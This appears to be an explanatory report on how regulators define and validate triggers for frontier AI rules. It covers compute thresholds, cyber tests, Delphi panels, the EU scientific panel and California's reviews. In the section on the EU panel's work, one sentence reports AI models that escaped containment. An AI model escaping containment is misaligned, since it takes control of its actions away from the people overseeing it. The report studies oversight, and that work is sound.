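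A smaller spread doesn't prove that a group has become more accurate, since people may move towards the middle just because others are there. The panel should publish the range and G's reasons along with the median, so that if G turns out to be right, the regulator can see what the others missed.

### What experts have said in real studies

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) used the Delphi method to ask 272 international experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged all 24 more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. For 18 of them, they put the chance above 10% over the next five years if business continues as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so experts who gave a high probability weren't necessarily expecting mass deaths.

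These results are most useful at the first step of designing a trigger, when a regulator chooses which hazards to target. The experts also thought that AI users and the public were the most vulnerable, and that developers of general-purpose AI, governments and other governance bodies had the most responsibility for reducing the risks. That last view supports placing duties on developers, but it doesn't help a regulator choose between a compute count and a hazard test.

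In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 took part. The participants wanted several kinds of threshold, each with its own purpose, and didn't want AI companies or governments to set them alone. Some valued training compute because it is easy to measure and verify, while others thought developers could game it or that it would soon stop working. But they widely agreed that a regulator should not use training compute alone to decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

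This was an ordinary survey, so the experts didn't revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. Some of the division over compute might have disappeared in a second round, as A's and F's did in the example, because participants may have understood the key terms differently. Schuett and colleagues note that "capability threshold" can mean a level of ability, either alone or together with the safeguards it requires. They also warn that asking so many questions about thresholds may have suggested to participants that thresholds are desirable. Some participants doubted that thresholds were the right tool.

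### Combining the measures

Once the panel has chosen its measures, it needs a rule for cases where they conflict. Suppose it is considering a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the cyber test, and a small firm trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that can break into the network. The model falls below the compute threshold but passes the cyber test.

If a model must meet all the conditions, this one is exempt because it used too little compute. California and Illinois apply their heaviest duties only when both a compute condition and a revenue condition are met. This approach spares small companies and reduces false alarms, but each added condition gives a developer another way to avoid the rules.

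If any one condition is enough, the cyber result brings the model under the law. The EU comes close to this, since a model can enter the systemic-risk class through its training compute or through a decision by the Commission. Under such a rule, a developer can avoid the duties only by staying below every threshold. The rule also produces more false alarms, because each measure adds its own.

A regulator can also test in stages, beginning with the cheapest measure and giving the expensive tests only to models that pass the earlier ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues' tiered benchmarks work like this. Suppose 200 models a year need checking, an automated cyber test costs $1,000 and a full expert evaluation costs $150,000. Evaluating every model would cost $30 million. If 20 models pass the automated test and go on to the experts, the total is

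200 × $1,000 + 20 × $150,000 = $3.2 million.

The savings come from stopping most models at an early stage. But a model that fails one stage never reaches the next, so testing in stages is a version of the all-conditions rule, and a first stage that is too strict will miss dangerous models. The small firm's model never takes the cyber test if the first stage requires 10^25 FLOP, but it takes the test and passes if the first stage requires only 10^23. The regulator could also send ten randomly chosen rejected models to the experts. That would cost another $1.5 million but would show whether the cheap tests were missing dangerous models.

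Easy measurements aren't always available early, though, since even an automated test needs a model to run on. For the network example, the best rule is probably a mixture in which planned training compute above 10^25 FLOP is enough to trigger duties before training, and smaller models go through staged testing before release.

### Drafting the definition

The panel can now write a definition:

*A covered model is a general-purpose AI model that meets either of these conditions:*

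*(a) its developer has used, or plans to use, more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, counted as Annex A requires; or*

*(b) it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and breaks into at least 3 of the 10 networks in the current edition of the regulator's cyber test, using the tools and spending limit in Annex B.*

Most of the work is in the annexes. Annex A has to cover synthetic data, discarded samples and merged models. Annex B has to specify the software, the budget and how to score cheating. The text also needs to define "developer" to include the coordinator of a volunteer project, and to specify who runs the cyber test and when.

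The panel should test its draft on difficult cases before submitting it. A commentary in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes one involving California's SB 53. Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the law counts the compute used to train the original model, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service. If it doesn't, companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which sell AI tools for programmers and lawyers, could fine-tune open models and offer products near the frontier with limited oversight. The commentary recommends counting all the compute but narrowing the definition of a frontier developer.

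Lawmakers also have to decide who can change the numbers. The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, and the Legislature has to pass it. If the statute stated the purpose and left the numbers to annexes that an agency can amend, updates would be faster, but the agency would have more power over which companies the law covers.

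### The Joint Research Centre's expert pool

The EU has already carried out part of this process. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, first studied general-purpose models internally, with two outside experts, and concluded that the subject needed more scientific work. From September 2024 to June 2025, the JRC managed a pool of 15 external experts and worked closely with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

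The pool's main product was six reports, which the Joint Research Centre announced in October 2025. They cover training compute, generality, modified models, general capability, safety benchmarks and reach. The experts also commented on the Commission's guidelines for providers. The reports are advisory. Their editors stress that the reports don't represent the Commission's position and that many of the problems still have no widely accepted solution.

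Dividing the subject this way let specialists go into detail, but none of the six reports is devoted to combining the measures. The Commission still has to decide what to do with a model that has low compute, a high capability score and few users. Erben and colleagues state that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim in their report, so a reader can't tell how many of the four supported a particular recommendation. Recorded estimates from all 15 experts would have shown where they agreed.

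### The EU's scientific panel

The EU now has a permanent panel as well. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can advise on which models belong in the systemic-risk class and help develop benchmarks and other ways to evaluate capabilities. The Commission opened applications in June 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began.

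The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission filled all 60 places. Most members work in academia, and their fields include capability evaluation, cyber risk and the measurement of compute.

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. The panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, or 31 votes when the panel is full. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to act. It can request information, evaluate the model or demand changes. The alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as posing systemic risk.

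An alert can catch a dangerous model below the compute threshold, but only if a member notices the model and persuades 30 colleagues. Members can start work on an alert themselves, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. A panel of busy academics may therefore produce few alerts unless the office asks for help.

By November 2026 the panel was working mainly on incidents and planning its own programme. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members had contributed questions to the information requests the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment. They had also begun to define their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

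### California's yearly review

California requires a regular review but no standing panel. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The California Business and Professions Code requires the department to consider recent evidence, international standards and federal rules, and to align with a federal definition where that fits the purposes of the state law.

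The California Department of Technology must also consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. For the first review, it accepted comments through an online form until June 2026. A form is open to more people than a panel of 60, but it attracts those with the time and motive to write. The respondents also don't see each other's reasons or revise their answers, so the department has to weigh the conflicting claims itself. It could do this better by giving the most important disputed questions to a small Delphi group.

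### Weaknesses and remedies

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. Participants in Schuett and colleagues' survey worried that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. During their term, members of the EU panel can't be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare their interests, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

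These rules leave some room for bias. They don't exclude former employees, who may bring useful knowledge but also old loyalties. Experts can also be attached to their own ideas. Marius Hobbhahn and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who co-wrote JRC studies, now sit on the panel, and so does José Hernández-Orallo, lead author on the centre's earlier internal study. They are obvious choices, but someone else should lead any assessment of their proposals. The Commission already has to consider conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks, and could apply that rule here.

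Secrecy limits what even an honest panel can learn. Erben and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was the only company with a recently released reasoning model that had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute. They based much of their advice on limited data and informal conversations with AI company employees.

The EU's remedy is to let the panel request information from companies. The member leading a task, called the rapporteur, needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members if it is full, and must show that the task can't be done without the information. The AI Office can refuse. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request to the company, and only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, can see the reply. This protects trade secrets, but at least 28 of the 31 votes for an alert could come from members who haven't seen the confidential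 evidence. Letting the whole panel read the evidence in a secure room would help, though it would increase the risk of leaks.

Panel members with similar backgrounds can all overlook the same problems. At least four-fifths of the EU panel must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one country in this group. Eleven current members come from other countries, including two each from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. These limits spread the places across Europe, but they may exclude some specialists, since most leading developers are American or Chinese. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, 268 of the 379 people invited belonged to a network of experts that advises the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, so policy specialists may have influenced the results more than engineers did.

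Hearings can bring in other views without giving companies a vote. The EU panel can hold them with outside groups if at least three members ask, and the Commission must publish the conclusions. Schuett and colleagues ran a public consultation alongside their survey for the same reason.

Experts may also be poor at predicting how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Feedback between rounds can correct a misreading of the question, as it did for A and F, but not a mistake that everyone shares. In the network example, if the experts underestimate how quickly small models will improve, the true number could be well above 15, and G's estimate might have been the closest.

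The usual remedy for inaccurate estimates is to track each expert's accuracy. A facilitator can mix long-range questions with ones that will be answered within months, and give more weight to experts whose earlier estimates were accurate. If the group's past answers to similar questions averaged half the true figure, the regulator might treat an estimate of 15 as closer to 30, though a correction based on only a few questions would be unreliable. The regulator should also ask about the next six months rather than the next five years when the decision allows. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that an expert group could help with their six-monthly updates.

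## How a metric is validated and revised

An expert panel's draft definition is a prediction about which models are dangerous. To validate it, a regulator checks whether it covers the models that later prove hazardous, excludes the others, and gives the same result when different people apply it to the same model.

To describe a trigger's errors, a regulator needs both its sensitivity, which is the share of hazardous models it flags, and its precision, which is the share of flagged models that are hazardous. A rule that covered every model would have perfect sensitivity but very poor precision.

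### Error rates in a worked case

Suppose developers release 200 general-purpose models in a year, and 10 of them are hazardous because they can break into an ordinary company's network. A compute threshold flags 40 models, of which 8 are hazardous and 32 are false alarms. Its sensitivity is 8/10, or 80%, and its precision is 8/40, or 20%.

For example, a cyber test might catch 90% of hazardous models and wrongly flag 5% of the others. If a regulator tests 200 models, 10 of which are hazardous, it will on average catch 9 hazardous models and wrongly flag 9.5 harmless ones (190 × 0.05).

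The regulator could also combine the two measures. If a model has to meet both conditions, the rule catches 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 hazardous models and flags 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 harmless ones. If either condition is enough, the test adds 90% of the 2 hazardous models that compute missed and 5% of the 158 harmless models that compute spared:

8 + 2 × 0.9 = 9.8 hazardous models caught

32 + 158 × 0.05 = 39.9 false alarms

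| Rule | Hazardous models caught | False alarms | Sensitivity | Precision | Models to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 8 | 32 | 80% | 20% | None |
| Test alone | 9 | 9.5 | 90% | 49% | 200 |
| Both required | 7.2 | 1.6 | 72% | 82% | 40 |
| Either sufficient | 9.8 | 39.9 | 98% | 20% | 160 |

The best rule depends on how many false alarms the regulator would accept to avoid one miss. Using the test alone avoids 1.8 more misses than requiring both conditions but adds 7.9 false alarms, or about 4 for each miss avoided. Moving from the test alone to the either-condition rule avoids another 0.8 misses but adds 30.4 false alarms, or 38 for each miss avoided. That may be acceptable if a false alarm only leads to paperwork, but probably not if it delays a release. These ratios leave out the cost of testing, which favours the rule that tests only 40 models.

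Precision also changes with the number of hazardous models. If only 2 of the 200 were hazardous, the same test would catch 1.8 of them and flag 9.9 harmless ones, and its precision would fall from 49% to 15%. A regulator can't assume that the precision it measured in one year will hold in the next, even if the test is as good as before.

### When two measures share a blind spot

The figures for the combined rules assume that the errors are independent, meaning that the test is no more likely to miss a model the compute threshold missed than one it caught. This is often untrue. For example, a small model that can break into a network only after very long reasoning will fall below the compute threshold because its training used little compute. The cyber test may also miss it if the tester sets a low token limit.

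Suppose the test misses one of the 10 hazardous models, and compute also missed that model. The either-condition rule then catches 9 models and misses 1, instead of missing an average of 0.2. If the test missed both of the models that compute missed and caught the other 8, adding it to the compute threshold would catch no additional hazardous models and would still produce about 8 more false alarms.

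False alarms can overlap too, because large harmless models tend to be generally capable and may do well enough on a cyber test to be flagged. If all 9.5 of the test's false alarms were among the 32 harmless models above the compute threshold, requiring both conditions would produce 9.5 false alarms instead of 1.6, and precision would be about 43% instead of 82%.

A regulator can look for this by recording both results for every model it evaluates and counting how often the two measures are both wrong about the same model, which their separate error rates don't show. In the example of the small reasoning model, a larger token budget would help more than a third measure with the same blind spot.

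### The same answer in different hands

A trigger that has low error rates when its designers use it can have high ones when others do. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one set of test software and 99.9% with another. Evaluators can also disagree when they interpret the same evidence.

When hazards are rare, simple agreement is a misleading measure of how consistently evaluators judge models. Suppose two evaluators each flag 10 of 200 models, but only 2 of them are the same. They agree on those 2 and on the 182 that neither flagged, or 92% of the total. But two evaluators who each flagged 5% of the models at random would agree about 90.5% of the time.

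Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For these two evaluators, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, which shows how little they agree about which models are dangerous much better than the 92% agreement rate does.

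A second rater checked seven randomly chosen items from Ansari's four-point readiness ratings and agreed on five. The ordinary kappa was 0.53, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 39% of the time. A weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.74. Both disagreements were of one step, which counts one-ninth as much as a three-step difference under this weighting.

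By a common convention, the weighted kappa of 0.74 is "substantial" agreement and the ordinary kappa of 0.53 is "moderate". Ansari chose the weighted version in advance, so the choice did not depend on which figure was higher, and warns against reading too much into the result. With only seven items, one different answer changes kappa a great deal. Assuming the same rate of chance agreement, the ordinary kappa would have been about 0.30 if the raters had matched on 4 items and about 0.77 if they had matched on 6. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of agreement runs from about 36% to 92%.

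A check this small can help find unclear definitions, because the raters can discuss the items they rated differently and reword the scale. But it can't show that a rating is reliable enough to base legal duties on. A regulator would need roughly 80 items to estimate an agreement rate of about 71% to within 10 percentage points. If the law has a single cut-off, the regulator should also rely on the ordinary kappa, since a difference of one step could then decide whether a company has any duties.

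### Why the true error rates are hard to find

The worked case assumes that someone knows which 10 models are hazardous. In practice, there are few recorded harms to check against, especially for rare events such as an attack with a biological weapon. Regulators therefore use dangerous capabilities as a substitute for harm. Erben and colleagues warn that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk is still poorly understood. That relationship can also change, because a skill that is dangerous at first may matter less once people have built defences against it.

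Expert evaluation can provisionally establish whether each model should have been flagged, but it has to be separate from the trigger. If the regulator uses the same cyber test to flag models and to decide which flags were correct, the trigger will appear to make no errors.

Misses are especially hard to count because regulators mostly examine the models that a trigger has flagged. In the worked case, a regulator that evaluated only the 40 models above the compute threshold would find 8 hazardous ones and have no record of the other 2. If it also checked a random sample of 10 of the remaining 160 models and found nothing, that would be weak evidence that none were hazardous, because the sample would have only a 12% chance of including at least one of the 2. The regulator would need to check 47 to have an even chance.

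When precautions succeed, the regulator also can't observe what would have happened without them. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and restricted its most advanced cyber features. If nobody commits a serious attack with Astra, the restrictions may have worked, or the model may have been less dangerous than OpenAI thought. If the regulator counted only harms, an effective trigger would look like a false alarm. The regulator can reduce this problem by judging the trigger against tests of the model without safeguards, and examining blocked attempts and incidents that nearly caused harm.

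Checking a metric against serious incidents requires good records from before they happen. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice on systemic risk, warns that information about the causes of a serious incident is often dispersed, and that companies may lose or overwrite it before they notice the incident. Companies that sign the Code must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. A regulator could later compare these estimates with what happened, and so get some evidence of how well the companies predict risk without waiting for a disaster.

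A metric that worked on past models may also stop working once it has legal consequences. Developers of older models had no reason to stay below 10^25 FLOP, so a back-test on those models can't show how developers will respond to the rule. Erben and colleagues expect each legal definition to encourage designs that comply technically but defeat its purpose.

If many models have reported compute just below the threshold and few report compute just above it, some developers are probably adjusting their training runs or their accounting to stay below it. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, and protecting employees who report violations. An unusually good result does not prove that the report is false, though, because distillation or a better training method could also produce it.

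A regulator that tries enough metrics and cut-offs on the same models will find one that separates last year's dangerous models from the rest by luck. It can guard against this by choosing the threshold using models released up to a certain date and testing it only on later ones. Even then, evidence will accumulate slowly. If 8 of the next 10 hazardous models exceeded the threshold, the share it would catch in the long run could still be anywhere from about 49% to 94% (95% confidence interval).

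### Back-testing the EU's 10^25

The EU threshold is meant to identify models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a back-test should compare the models above it with that group. Erben and colleagues suggest aiming for the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In a statement accompanying the final text of the Code in July 2025, the experts whom the European Commission appointed to lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had similarly assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

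Public counts of models above the threshold are unreliable. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* cites a second-hand report that Epoch AI's count had passed 30 by May 2026. A month earlier, Tech Jack Solutions had put the number in Epoch AI's database at 12 "notable" models. The total is unlikely to have more than doubled in a month, so the two figures probably follow different counting rules. Neither is a sound basis for a decision.

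| Date | What the figure describes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Providers that the Code's drafters expected to have systemic-risk duties | 5 to 15 |
| July 2025 | Models above 10^25 within a few years, according to estimates the drafters cited | Hundreds |
| April 2026 | Notable models above 10^25, according to Tech Jack Solutions | 12 |
| April 2026 | Models that Bertuzzi expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months | Tens |
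| May 2026 | Models above 10^25, according to Tech Jack Solutions | More than 30 |

The threshold's precision is the share of models above it that are among the 20 most advanced, so the number of models above it limits how precise it can be. If 12 models exceed it, its precision could be 100%. If 31 do, its precision is at most 20/31, or 65%. If 200 do, it is at most 10%.

These counts are all consistent with the drafters' assumption about providers, because one company can have several models above the threshold. Thirty models from ten companies would easily fit that assumption, but keeping 200 models within 15 providers would require an average of about 13 models each. Older models also add to the total, because they stay above the threshold when they are no longer advanced.

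An outside count also depends on uncertain estimates of training compute. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, a model listed at 2 × 10^25 FLOP may have used between 6.7 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^25. The Commission probably has a better count, because providers must notify it when a model crosses the threshold.

These figures give some idea of precision but none of sensitivity. Measuring sensitivity would require finding the advanced models below the threshold. At least one model above the threshold, Llama 3.1 405B, was clearly not among the leaders. It used nearly four times the threshold amount of compute but scored well below GPT-4o on Hobbhahn and colleagues' measure.

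### Raising the threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argued that the lower threshold would capture too many models, including previous-generation ones that probably don't pose systemic risks, and that the regulator should concentrate on no more models than it can evaluate properly.

Some governments and companies wanted a higher threshold for commercial reasons. France and Germany pushed for one to reduce the burden on their own firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Commission's proposal to amend the Act had missed the chance to raise an "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025). Bertuzzi reports that experts including the AI researcher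 Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold, together with a way for providers to rebut the presumption.

If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, a single tenfold increase in the 10^25 threshold would offset only 17 to 20 months of growth. After that, the threshold would be as low relative to the largest models as it was before the increase.

Raising the threshold also gives regulators less warning about smaller models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, even if better methods had made it as dangerous as an older model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Article 51 gives the European Commission two examples of reasons to amend the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can pass a fixed number, while algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it if the aim is to follow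 a fixed level of danger.

### Tying the threshold to the largest training runs

A relative threshold would rise without a new decision for each increase. Erben and colleagues give the example of a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The table compares this threshold with fixed ones, assuming that the largest run starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a figure chosen for illustration, and grows fivefold a year.

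| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^28 |
| Fixed threshold of 10^25, as a share of the largest run | 1/50 | 1/250 | 1/1,250 |
| Fixed threshold of 10^26, as a share of the largest run | 1/5 | 1/25 | 1/125 |
| Relative threshold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^27 |

After two years, the 10^26 threshold would be a smaller fraction of the largest run's compute than the 10^25 threshold is at the start. The relative threshold would still cover only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run.

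But a company's duties would then depend on what its competitors do. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be covered now and exempt a year later without having changed. Exempting it is reasonable if the rule is meant to cover the most advanced models, but hard to defend if the model can help someone attack a hospital. A company planning a long training run also wouldn't know which threshold would apply when it finished.

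If a threshold is based on the largest training run, one exceptional run could move it for everyone, and a secret or badly estimated run could put it in the wrong place. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest basing it on the overall trend in frontier training compute. If a company trained a model with four times the compute that the trend predicted, a rule based on the largest run would quadruple the threshold, while a rule based on the trend would hardly move it. The regulator could publish the threshold once a year to help companies plan.

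### Reviewing the threshold twice a year

Erben and colleagues propose reviewing any threshold every six months. The regulator and outside experts would look at how many models the threshold captures, recent gains in capability and evidence about algorithmic efficiency. They could also call an extra review after an unexpected development.

At the historical rate, frontier training compute roughly doubles in six months and grows 16- to 25-fold in two years. The drafters suggested reviewing the Code's safety chapter about every two years, which may suit a text about risk management but would be slow for a compute threshold.

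A regulator can review a threshold often without changing it often. A company that has just hired people to meet its duties will be annoyed if those duties end and then return six months later. The regulator could require a substantial change in the evidence before it moves the threshold. It could also publish a list of the models that would enter or leave the regulated class, which would show the effect of a revision better than the new threshold alone.

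A review also needs a stated purpose for the threshold. If 60 models are above it, that is evidence for raising it when the purpose is to find the 20 most advanced models, but 60 might be too few when the purpose is to find every model that can break into a company's network.

### Leaving the number and correcting individual cases

The Commission could also leave the threshold at 10^25 and deal with the errors one model at a time. It can designate dangerous models below the threshold, and providers above it can argue that their models don't belong in the class.

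Designation corrects only misses, not the growing number of false alarms. The Code's drafters wanted a fast and reliable procedure for contesting the presumption of systemic risk in those cases. They also suggested thresholds based on capabilities, and a public statement that the Commission would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. That statement could relieve many providers quickly, but they would remain in the class and would depend on the Commission not changing its priorities.

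Case-by-case correction takes staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in the summer of 2026. The drafters had recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and creating a separate team to follow developments at the frontier, which was nobody's job in the office at the time. Even 100 people would be stretched if 200 providers filed technical arguments for exemption, and those filings might delay work on the models that most needed attention.

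### The case for compute as a filter

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (Transformer, 2024) argues, as Heim does, for using compute only to decide which models to test. Testing every new model would heavily burden start-ups, and most tests would examine models with almost no chance of being dangerous.

In the worked case, 5% of all 200 models are hazardous, compared with 20% of the 40 above the compute threshold. Applying the cyber test only to those 40 raises its precision from 49% to 82% and avoids 160 tests, but the test then catches 7.2 hazardous models instead of 9.

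Transformer's proposal is also designed to find the first model with a new dangerous ability. In its example, the threshold is above GPT-4's training compute and below the amount expected for GPT-5. If tests found nothing dangerous at that level, the government would raise the threshold and wait for the next generation. The article leaves open how to deal with the same abilities when they later spread to smaller models.

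The spread of dangerous abilities to smaller models has since become a practical problem, as Anthropic's CB-1 label for the small Haiku 5.5 shows. Once tests have found a dangerous ability in a large model, the regulator has a reason to start checking smaller models for that ability with cheap automated tests, even if it still relies on the compute threshold to catch new abilities.

### What the Commission has decided

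The Commission has considered a new threshold for well over a year. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans for an update. In November, it proposed changes to the AI Act, but none to the threshold.

In an internal document from February 2026, the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that it gave lower priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. That made it harder to keep the threshold at 10^25 and rely on designation, although LexisNexis notes that a lower priority did not necessarily rule out adoption in 2026.

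The July amendments to the Act left the threshold unchanged, and the AI Office was still gathering evidence in the autumn. Uuk reports that on 16 November the Office presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial groups. A week later the Office discussed its scientific priorities with the expert panel, but the European Commission announced no new threshold after that meeting.

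As far as the public record shows, the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in December 2026.
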